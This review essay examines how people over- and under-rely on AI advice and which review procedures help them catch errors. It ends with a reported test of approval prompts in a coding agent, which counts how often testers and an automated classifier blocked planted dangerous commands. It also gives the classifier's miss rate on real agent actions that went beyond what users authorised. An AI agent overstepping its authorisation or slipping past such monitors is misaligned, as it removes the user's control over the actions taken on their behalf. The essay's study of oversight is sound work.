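In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) used a real AI system with its own mistakes, instead of planting errors as researchers did in other experiments. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. Sometimes the radiologists also saw the AI's estimated probability of each condition, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers judged accuracy by comparing the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

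By that standard the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. When they saw its predictions, the average distance between their estimates and the AI's fell by 18.3 per cent, but their accuracy didn't improve on average. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their errors by 4 per cent. The results were not significantly different for radiologists who could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy.

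Gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out in the average. The AI helped when the radiologist was unsure, and when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. It did harm when its prediction was uncertain, or when the radiologist had been confident, and usually right, that nothing was wrong. For example, if the AI predicted a 40 per cent chance of the condition, a radiologist might order follow-up for a patient she would otherwise have cleared.

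Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern with a model of how a person combines two pieces of evidence:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × AI evidence + d × log odds from own reading

The AI evidence is the logarithm of how many times more often the AI makes that prediction when the condition is present than when it is absent. Someone who combines the evidence correctly has b = d = 1, provided the first term counts only what the AI adds to her own reading. Automation bias means b is larger than d, so the AI gets too much weight. The radiologists instead had b smaller than d, so they gave the AI too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect.

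The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same X-ray. This second mistake is how the AI could make their decisions worse. Giving its prediction too little weight could not have done so alone, because a person who underweights good evidence still moves in the right direction, just not far enough.

Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance of disease at 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1. The AI then makes a prediction that is four times as common in patients with the disease as in patients without it. If the two readings are independent, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. If the AI has only picked up the same shadow, its prediction adds nothing and she should stay at 80 per cent. If she instead treats the readings as independent but gives the AI's only half the weight an independent reading deserves,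 she ends up at 8 to 1, or 89 per cent, which is still too far towards the AI.

Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They assume the radiologists' behaviour is fixed, so better training might change the result.

An earlier trial also found that physicians did not get the full benefit of a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 50 physicians had an hour for up to six written cases, and half of them could consult the model, GPT-4. Those with the model scored 76 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Sánchez reports that GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The physicians may have rejected good answers or never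 asked the questions that would have produced them, but the scores don't show which.

### Fact-checkers who worked less when the AI was confident

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied weighting and effort together. In July 2024 they asked 1,501 Americans to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each person judged 30 statements, could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each right answer as well as a chance of winning $20. Each statement appeared with GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates, so about 80 per cent of the statements with an estimate of 80 per cent were true.

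The participants were right 73.5 per cent of the time, almost the same as the 73.3 per cent they would have scored by always following the AI. They did better than the AI when it was uncertain. When its estimate was 50 per cent, and following it was no better than chance, they were right 62 per cent of the time. But when the estimate was below 33 per cent or above 69 per cent, they did worse than the AI because they overruled it too often.

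Participants also spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certain to be true than when the AI gave it a 50 per cent chance. This is sensible in itself, since a calibrated system is rarely wrong about statements it rates as certain. The researchers estimate that the reduced effort made the participants' own information only slightly less precise.

Overconfidence did more damage. When participants reported that a statement was definitely false, it was true 29 per cent of the time. In the formula used for the radiologists, the fact-checkers had a b of about 1 and a d above 1, which means they gave the AI roughly its proper weight but trusted their own information too much. The radiologists weighted their own reading about correctly and the AI too little. The two problems call for different remedies, because telling the fact-checkers how accurate the AI is would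 do little if their mistake is overrating their own information.

Even so, people were more accurate with the AI's estimates than without them. From the first round of data, Agarwal and colleagues predicted an accuracy of 67.3 per cent without the estimates, and a second experiment confirmed that withholding them significantly reduced accuracy. The best arrangement left cases to the AI when it was confident and gave the uncertain ones to people. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from 2026. People would still receive some of the statements, but dividing the work this way would be only negligibly more accurate than using the AI alone. This assumes that people would respond to a given probability from the new model as they did to the same probability from the old one.

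### How people can rely on AI too much and too little

The same reviewer can over-rely and under-rely on an AI in one session. Suppose an AI labels 100 statements true or false and gets 95 right. A reviewer overrules three of the wrong labels and seven of the right ones. She has caught 60 per cent of the errors, but accuracy has fallen from 95 to 91 per cent. Researchers who looked only at the five wrong labels would find that she missed two and might report over-reliance. If they instead compared her overall accuracy with the AI's, they would find that she should have accepted all its labels, and would report under-reliance.

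Some of the dispute therefore comes from researchers measuring different things. Dratsch and colleagues compared performance on right and wrong suggestions, which shows how much a wrong suggestion can sway people. The fact-checking experiment used overall accuracy, which treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. Suppose instead that the reviewer were approving drafts, and that each missed error wasted Lijo's 600 minutes while each false alarm wasted 10. Sending out all 100 drafts unchecked would waste 3,000 minutes. Her review would reduce that to 1,270 minutes plus her reviewing time, even though she rejected more correct drafts than wrong ones.

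The experiments also differ in ways that probably affect behaviour. Over-reliance is more likely when people can't easily judge the answer themselves. Inexperienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions more than experienced ones did, and online workers missed most of the errors that they needed to understand the emissions rules to spot. Over-reliance is also more likely when each rejection creates extra work, when people have a favourable attitude to AI and, for the Greek teachers, when the score was harsh.

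Under-reliance is more likely when people have already formed a firm view and the AI is better than they are. The fact-checkers overruled the AI's confident predictions based on their own information, and the radiologists reading X-rays started from their own interpretation. Both groups saw a probability and had to enter their own. Dratsch's radiologists saw a specific grade, which is easier to adopt unchanged. This difference in format may help explain the opposite results, but none of these experiments varied only the format.

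Sign-off resembles the conditions for over-reliance more closely than those for under-reliance. A reviewer usually receives a finished output, approval is the easiest response, and rejection creates work. She seldom has to record a probability before she approves. But the evidence of under-reliance suggests that she will sometimes reject correct outputs with great confidence, particularly if the AI is more accurate than she is.

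### What these experiments cannot show

Several features of the designs limit what an organisation can infer about its own reviewers.

| Experiment | Wrong advice | Tool | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | 12 of 40, planted | Simulated | No patient affected |
| Goulas and colleagues, grading | Every score, planted | Simulated | €0.50 to charity for taking part |
| Beck and colleagues, emissions | 4 of the 7 scored, planted | Simulated | £1.95, with a £0.75 bonus for some |
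| Cusacovich and colleagues, consultations | The tool's own mistakes | Real | None |
| Agarwal and colleagues, X-rays | The tool's own mistakes | Real | Fee per case for most, with a $120 bonus for some |
| Agarwal and colleagues, fact-checking | The tool's own mistakes, about 27% of statements | Real | 35 cents per right answer and a $20 lottery |

The error rates in these experiments are much higher than that of a tool that is wrong 3 per cent of the time. People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare (the low-prevalence effect), so they may catch a smaller share of an accurate system's errors than these experiments suggest.

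Low stakes may have the opposite effect. No pupil received the teachers' grades, and no patient depended on the radiologists' answers. A professional who could lose her licence might check more carefully, but she might also have a queue of work and a manager who wants it cleared, which these tasks left out. Small bonuses did not improve accuracy, but that is little evidence of how real responsibility would affect it.

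A simulated tool lets researchers control which errors appear, but its errors may be easier or harder to spot than those of a real system. It also gives people little chance to learn where the tool tends to fail. The experiments with real tools avoid this problem, but their correct answers are less certain. The five specialists who set the standard for the X-rays could be wrong. When Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky checked 50 of the statements from their own experiment, they disagreed with the official answer for three and found too little information to decide three more.

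Exposure was also short. Each teacher graded one exercise. Beck's workers spent about nine minutes on their ten tables, and the typical fact-checker finished in 44 minutes, including training. Some radiologists took part in four sessions, but the researchers spaced these at least two weeks apart so that the radiologists would forget the cases. The fact-checkers also learned the right answer after each statement, which few reviewers do at work. None of these experiments lasted long enough to measure complacency, which may take weeks or months to develop.

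## Experiments on procedures that make reviewers challenge an output

A reviewer who receives a finished AI output can approve it without forming her own view. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing when she sees the output, who else checks it, how much checking it gets and what information accompanies it. Any of these changes could help her catch more errors merely by making her reject more outputs, so a good test also counts how often she rejects correct ones.

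### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Judge-first review stops the AI's figure from influencing the reviewer's reading of the filing, and if her figure differs from the AI's, she has to deal with the difference. Psychologists class it as a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person think the case through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first one. Other forcing functions hold back part of the AI's information or have the reviewer say why its suggestion might be wrong.

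The best-known test of forcing functions with AI advice is a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of defences against manipulative chatbots, forcing functions reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, at least in single-decision tasks. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* notes that the versions that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones participants found frustrating or cumbersome. If a firm adopts judge-first review, some reviewers will probably look for a way round it, such as copying the AI's figure into the box meant for their own.

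*AI Watchdog* describes a later experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing procedures did not reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition, meaning they enjoy effortful thinking less.

People who have already reached an answer may also defend it too strongly. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets in which people judged things such as skin lesions, deepfake videos and the truth of news headlines. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, people kept that answer only slightly more often if the AI was wrong (80 per cent of the time) than if it was right (66 per cent). The data can't show how the same people would have acted without a first answer to defend, so committing to an answer first may not be the cause.

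In a full judge-first review of a brief with twenty figures, the reviewer repeats the AI's work by extracting every figure herself before she sees the draft. The firm could reduce this work by asking her to extract only three or four figures, chosen at random. That would also help estimate the system's error rate, but the ordinary check would still have to catch most individual errors.

### A second reviewer who doesn't know the first answer

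A second reviewer who knows the first answer is less likely to find what the first reviewer missed. In hospitals, a colleague often has to confirm a medicine before a nurse gives it to a child. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* describes an independent check as one in which the second nurse compares the prepared medicine with the original order, and looks at the first nurse's verification only after finishing her own. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by asking, "This is 5 millilitres, isn't it?"

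For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook and colleagues had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. A reviewer who did not know how each dose had been checked then compared the observations with the medical records to find errors.

Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses completed one for 94 per cent of them, but only 36 checks, or 1 per cent, were independent. Almost all the rest were primed. The required double-checks were not significantly associated with errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), and each took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per thousand doses. This is good evidence that primed checks achieve little, but there were too few independent checks to show much about their effect.

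For another 1,577 doses, the check was optional, and nurses chose to do it for 416. Errors were less likely in those 416 doses (odds ratio 0.71, 0.54 to 0.95). A check may work better when a nurse asks for it because something looks odd, or the nurses who asked may have been more careful already. An observational study can't separate these explanations.

Other hospital evidence is also discouraging. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could have caught at the double-check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the nurses checked the erroneous step together and did not recognise the error. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older, more favourable comparison, which found 2.12 errors per thousand medicines with double-checking and 2.98 without. If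 each check took as long as the ones Westbrook and colleagues timed, preventing one error would take about 124 hours of checking. A systematic review cited in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* judged the evidence insufficient and noted that most comparisons had not established how often the checks were independent.

Berger and colleagues propose a form of independent review in which a person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. The answer stands if they agree, and a second person breaks the tie if they don't. The researchers simulated this procedure using answers that people had given without AI help, and compared it with the usual practice of showing people the AI's advice. The procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate on average, and more accurate in all ten datasets. It needed the second person in 22 to 49 per cent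 of cases, depending on the task.

The procedure's gain came from accepting more of the AI's right answers. When the AI was wrong, the procedure did 11.9 percentage points worse than ordinary advice. The tiebreaker rejected a wrong AI answer only 47 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for people defending their own first answer. The same cases were often hard for both people and AI systems, so a second person was likely to make the AI's mistake too.

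Accuracy still rose overall because the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases. Per 100 cases, reviewers using the procedure rejected about 8 fewer of the AI's right answers but accepted about 2.7 more of its wrong ones. An organisation would therefore be better off with ordinary advice if it considers accepting a wrong answer more than about three times as bad as rejecting a right one. In Lijo's example, accepting a wrong answer wasted 60 times as much time as rejecting a right one.

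Accuracy also depends heavily on who the tiebreaker is. When the first person was among the weakest third, adding a tiebreaker from the strongest third gave accuracy 17 points higher than giving the first person AI advice. Berger and colleagues suggest reserving senior staff for this role, since only a minority of cases need a tiebreaker.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial with real patients in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement performed better than the usual two readers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that when AI replaced one of the two radiologists, the pair found about as many cancers as two radiologists, or slightly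 more (a ratio of 1.04, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). The AI could contribute new information because the radiologists had not adjusted their readings to match it.

### More checking for riskier cases

Giving every case a second reader is expensive, and most cases don't need one. The MASAI trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram, tested whether an AI system could identify the cases that do. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

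Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Counting these cancers measures missed cases without relying on the reviewers' own opinion.

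| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent. If workload means the number of readings, this implies about 12 per cent of examinations had two readers. Sánchez describes an interim analysis of 80,033 women in which the false-positive rate was 1.5 per cent in both groups.

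The reduction in interval cancers, from 93 to 82, could be due to chance. The ratio between the two rates was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20 per cent worse on this measure. It did show this, but it did not show that AI-supported reading was better.

Sensitivity rose significantly, but it also rises when screening finds cancers that would never have caused harm. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per thousand women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per thousand. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes most of the cancers found through AI-supported reading as small, invasive and not yet in the lymph nodes, which suggests that many were worth finding. Longer follow-up would show more clearly how many.

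A risk score can direct attention only to problems that the AI detects. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested the software version used in MASAI on past mammograms. That version gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers radiologists found at screening, but to only 45.0 per cent of interval cancers, which screening had missed. Under MASAI's rule, only one reader would have examined more than half of the interval cancers. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5 per cent but left the second almost unchanged, at 44.5 per cent.

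The trial also can't separate the benefit of the allocation of readers from that of the marks on the images, since the AI-supported group had both. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* includes another Korean study, in which single readers found 13.8 per cent more cancers with AI support, so the marks may account for part of the benefit.

The investment firm could copy the method by sending briefs on companies with restated accounts or foreign currencies to a second reviewer. It would first need to know whether those briefs contain more errors. It should also fully check a few apparently safe briefs each month, because otherwise nobody would find errors in briefs that the risk rule doesn't flag.

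### Warnings about AI error

A warning takes almost no time, so even a small benefit makes it attractive. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments with an invented medical task. Participants decided whether a patient had a disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in tissue samples. An AI made a suggestion for each of 60 samples, and its mistakes were either all missed cases or all false alarms. Participants then judged 25 more samples without the AI, so the researchers could see whether they had picked up its bias.

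In the first experiment, with 175 people, some read that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time and others that it was right 80 per cent of the time. The two statements are equivalent, but people who read about the errors followed fewer wrong suggestions and acquired less of the bias. In the second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning that AI can make errors and be biased also reduced the bias people acquired.

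The third experiment, with 243 people in total, added a group who worked without AI suggestions. The warning again gave some protection, but people with AI support still made more errors than those without it. Participants could do the task well unaided, so removing the AI would have been the most effective safeguard for them.

Earlier work suggests that warnings can also make people reject good advice. Vicente and Matute describe experiments by Kim and Song in which people became less likely to accept an AI's recommendations after reading any figure for its accuracy or error rate. In Vicente and Matute's own experiments, participants encountered errors in about one sample in five, which would have reminded them that the warning was true. A reviewer whose system is wrong 3 per cent of the time sees the same warning beside long runs of correct figures and may stop noticing it.

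### Explanations

An explanation can help a reviewer find a flaw in the AI's reasoning, but it can also persuade her that a wrong answer is right. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares these effects in an experiment with 257 medical students in China. Each student read 15 cases and, for each case, chose among five medicines by dividing 100 points between them. The student then saw GPT-4o's recommendation and could divide the points again. Half the students also saw the model's reasons. The model was right 73.4 per cent of the time, while the students had scored 61.7 per cent in a similar test without help.

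Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the recommendation was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the recommendation was wrong. An earlier working-paper version, *AI Transparency Paradox*, gives 4.3 and 4.6 points. Both versions report an overall gain of a little over 3 points. Weighted by how often the model was right, the later figures average to a gain of 3.3 points and the earlier ones to only 1.9, so the later version is more consistent with the reported overall gain.

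The overall gain is useful if the aim is to get as many answers right as possible, but the explanations made things worse for a reviewer whose job is to find errors. Students who saw them were more willing to accept the AI's advice, whether or not it was right. They also became more confident when the AI was wrong. All the students had recorded a judgement before they saw the advice, so judge-first review did not prevent the effect, although it might have reduced it.

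Khanna and colleagues attribute the result to how language models write. A person who is unsure tends to hesitate or hedge, and listeners use this to judge how far to trust an explanation, but a language model can give equally fluent reasons for a right and a wrong answer. Explanations still lowered accuracy on wrong recommendations when the model gave its top two choices with percentages, by 6.6 points compared with 3.1 points when it named a single medicine.

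Other studies agree more about the harm from AI explanations than about the benefit. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve them. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13 per cent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 per cent when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing reason. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, which may concern the same research, adds that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

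Expertise may protect a reviewer because she can test the reasons against what she already knows, but it may not help an expert who is open to correction when the AI's mistake is persuasive. Among the Chinese students, those who knew more and were suitably unsure lost 12.4 points from explanations when the AI was wrong, while weaker and overconfident students gained overall.

The format of an explanation can also affect reviewers' accuracy. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 difficult cases. One group worked alone. The others saw one of three outputs from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a step-by-step account of how the model reached its answer. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step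 account were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons help doctors identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures on how often doctors followed wrong advice give this little support. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists adopted the diagnosis 30.4 per cent of the time with step-by-step reasons and 30.6 per cent with the plain answer. With the ranked list, they adopted the wrong first choice 80.0 per cent of the time. The list seems to have made the model's mistakes look like the result of careful comparison.

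Part of the step-by-step format's advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75 per cent when it gave a plain answer, and 65 per cent when judged by the first choice on its list. The step-by-step format still did better after researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct, but they found no significant effect in the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. With 20 cases and only four to seven wrong diagnoses in each format, the experiment is too small to show how well any of the formats exposes an error.

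Explanations that combine text and images may help reviewers more than text alone. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays with different kinds of AI explanation. Written explanations led to over-reliance, but text combined with a map of the image areas that influenced the AI was the most useful. The map lets doctors examine those areas and judge for themselves. This fits five earlier studies with 731 people, summarised in *AI Watchdog*, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task from scratch.

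### Evidence that is quick to check

A citation to the right passage is the clearest example of an aid that makes checking easier. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built such an aid for courts in Los Angeles and describe it in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). If someone who is sued over a debt doesn't respond, the court can grant the creditor a default judgment. Court attorneys first have to confirm that the claim meets more than a dozen legal requirements. They have about four minutes per case to review about 55 pages of documents.

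The researchers first checked how well this sign-off worked. They had law students review 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment, and took the majority view of three students on each requirement. In 4 per cent of cases, the review found a defect that should have prevented the judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. In 10 per cent, the court should have reduced the amount. In 32 per cent, there was another error that the creditor should have had to correct before getting judgment.

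One assistant uses language models to decide whether a case meets each of seven requirements. For each decision, it quotes the relevant passage or table and highlights it in the original document so the reviewer can confirm it at a glance. In a controlled experiment with 66 law students, those who used the assistant were 6.0 per cent more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9 per cent less time than those without it. As search theory predicts when errors become easier to find, the gains were greatest on requirements that involved long searches through the documents, where errors fell by up to 62 per cent and time by up to 34 per cent.

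The students without the assistant had no AI help, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the citations. An earlier study that Worledge and colleagues discuss comes closer to doing so. In that study, 206 law students read legal complaints with AI highlighting or AI summaries. Highlighting cut the time they needed by 30 per cent with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone saved no time and improved nothing. A reader can check a highlighted sentence immediately, but has to search the whole document to check a summary.

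Citations are less helpful when the AI has overlooked something. If it quotes one payment date and misses a later one on page 40, the quotation will match the document and the reviewer will have no reason to read on. Similarly, in the company briefs, a link from each figure to the filing would let a reviewer who reads the column heading catch a figure from the wrong quarter, but it wouldn't show that the company issued a correction a month later. A firm that uses citations should therefore also do a full search in some cases.

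### AI critics and debate

Reviewers may lack the knowledge to find a flaw even when they are looking at the right page. An AI critic is a model that argues against an output so that a human judge can consider the objection. In debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and the judge chooses between them. Both methods are part of research on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers hope that a person who couldn't find an error unaided will recognise it once a critic points it out.

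Whether debate appears to work depends on what researchers compare it with. In experiments from 2023 and 2024, judges who watched a debate were more accurate than judges who heard from a single consultant, which had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always trusted that consultant would be right only half the time, and organisations seldom use systems that are wrong so often. Open consultancy is a fairer comparison. The model argues for the answer it has chosen, so a judge who always agrees will be as accurate as the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, knew of no public test in which human judges did better with an oversight procedure than with open consultancy from a leading model.

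Their own paper, presented at the AI conference AAAI, reports two attempts. In the first, 192 people answered hard two-choice questions after talking with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time, and people who could question it freely were right 69 per cent of the time. Another group also read a short argument for each of the two answers, a minimal form of debate, and was right 73 per cent of the time. The arguments may have reduced the errors people introduced by overruling the model, but they didn't make people using the model more accurate than the model alone.

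The second experiment gave people far more time. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers answered 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They first estimated the probability of each answer, then read GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. Everyone then spent about 20 minutes researching online before giving a final estimate.

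Participants with the research questions were right 73 per cent of the time and those without them 74 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 was right on 75 per cent of the questions. Each participant spent about 16 hours on research but, on average, would have done as well by accepting every answer GPT-4 gave.

Research also made people more confident in the model's wrong answers. Their confidence rose less than it did for right answers, so the research had some value. Many treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support for the AI. "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct," one participant wrote about a wrong answer. Recording a first estimate gave little protection here, probably because most participants knew too little about surgery or Lojban to make an estimate worth defending.

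The research questions were a weak form of criticism. GPT-4 suggested what to look up without arguing that its answer was wrong. When its answer was wrong, subject experts thought only 39 per cent of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right one. The models are also several generations old. A current model might write sharper objections, but it might also defend its mistakes better. Recchia and colleagues caution that their results provide little evidence about stronger procedures, such as debates with several rounds.

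### When deference looks like oversight

Earlier research had seemed more promising. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who talked with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. They suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that people may have achieved part of the gain simply by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

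An example shows why this works and why it stops working. Suppose a person faces 100 two-choice questions, knows the answers to 40, and would have to guess the other 60.

| | Weaker AI | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right on the 40 questions she knows | 30 | 40 |
| AI right on the 60 she doesn't know | 45 | 50 |
| AI alone | 75 | 90 |
| Person alone | 70 | 70 |
| Person answers what she knows and defers on the rest | 85 | 90 |
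| AI errors she corrects | 10 of 25 | 0 of 10 |

With the weaker AI, the reviewer and the AI together score 85, well above what either scores alone. But the reviewer corrects only mistakes about things she already knew and accepts all 15 errors on the other questions, so the score makes her oversight look more successful than it is. When the AI improves enough to correctly answer every question she can, she adds nothing and accepts every remaining error.

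The conversations fit this account for factual questions. People who reached the right answer had sent the model fewer messages (4.5 on average) than those who reached the wrong one (5.6), and accuracy was highest when they sent none. If cross-examination had exposed many errors, longer conversations should have helped. But harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove that people were deferring. Conversation length made no difference on questions about long stories that participants had no time to read in full. Few participants could have known those answers in advance, so simple deference can't easily explain the gain on those questions.

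An organisation can test whether its reviewers catch errors only in cases they could have answered without the AI. To do this, it records which cases those are and calculates a separate catch rate for the rest. If that rate is close to zero, a high overall catch rate reflects what the reviewers already knew, and their value will shrink as the AI improves.

### Ranking the procedures

The table ranks the procedures from strongest to weakest evidence that they help reviewers find more errors. The order doesn't reflect the size of the benefit, because researchers measured it in too many different ways to compare.

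| Procedure | Best evidence in favour | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. More review for riskier cases | MASAI: a randomised trial with about 106,000 women and follow-up for missed cancers | Tested together with AI marks on the images |
| 2. Independent second review | ScreenTrustCAD, with real patients | Tiebreakers accepted more wrong AI answers in the simulation by Berger and colleagues |
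| 3. Evidence that is quick to check | Faster and more accurate review by law students (Worledge and colleagues) | No comparison with the same AI without citations |
| 4. Judge-first review and forced pauses | Less over-reliance in the 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues | No benefit in judgements of psychiatric risk |
| 5. Warnings | Three experiments with 616 people in all (Vicente and Matute) | An invented task, which people did better without the AI |
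| 6. AI critics and debate | Judges did better than with a consultant that was wrong half the time | No advantage over the model alone (Recchia and colleagues) |
| 7. Explanations | Higher accuracy with step-by-step reasons (Spitzer and colleagues) | Several experiments in which they made wrong answers more persuasive |

Judge-first review and warnings could easily swap places in this ranking, since one good workplace trial would outweigh all the existing evidence on either. Explanations rank last because much of the evidence is against them. They can make a team more accurate overall, but they are a poor choice for an organisation that relies on reviewers to catch the AI's mistakes.

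Double-checks rank second only when they are independent. Most hospital double-checks are primed and would rank near the bottom. A firm that asks a second person to countersign a brief after seeing the first signature is using a primed check, which Westbrook and colleagues found to have no measurable benefit.

Even the evidence for the top two procedures comes from radiologists looking for cancer with an AI's help, which is a different task from reviewing an AI's finished work. The researchers counted missed cancers regardless of whether the radiologist or the AI had missed them. Before relying on either procedure, the investment firm would need to plant errors in its own briefs and count how many its reviewers find.

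## Planted errors and approval records in working settings

In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of how often people stop a dangerous action when software asks them to approve it. Its coding agent, Claude Code, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In manual mode it asks the programmer for permission first. Each prompt calls for a small sign-off, and a busy user may face hundreds in a day.

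Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

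Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6 per cent, blocked the command. Anthropic's automated classifier, an AI model that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

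Complacency would produce a fall like this, and the low-prevalence effect would keep the rate low throughout, since one dangerous command among dozens of safe ones is a rare target. But Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start, so differences between testers could explain part of the fall.

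Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, barely more than the classifier alone. The classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, but people blocked only 6 of the 116 that the classifier allowed. If their misses had been independent, people would have blocked about 16 of those 116, so the commands that were hard for the classifier were probably hard for people too.

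### How far Anthropic's result applies

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the result to explain why the classifier, which it calls auto mode, would become the default for most individual and team subscribers. It therefore stood to benefit if manual review performed poorly. The testers were also not working on their own code, and a programmer who could lose a week's work or her employer's customer records may read commands more carefully. In other ways detection should have been easier than in real work, since the testers knew about the evaluation and the command was clearly dangerous. The study can't show which influence was larger.

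It also does not report false alarms for either the testers or the classifier. An earlier engineering post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions. The classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic collected these cases from actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so the sample leaves out any that nobody noticed.

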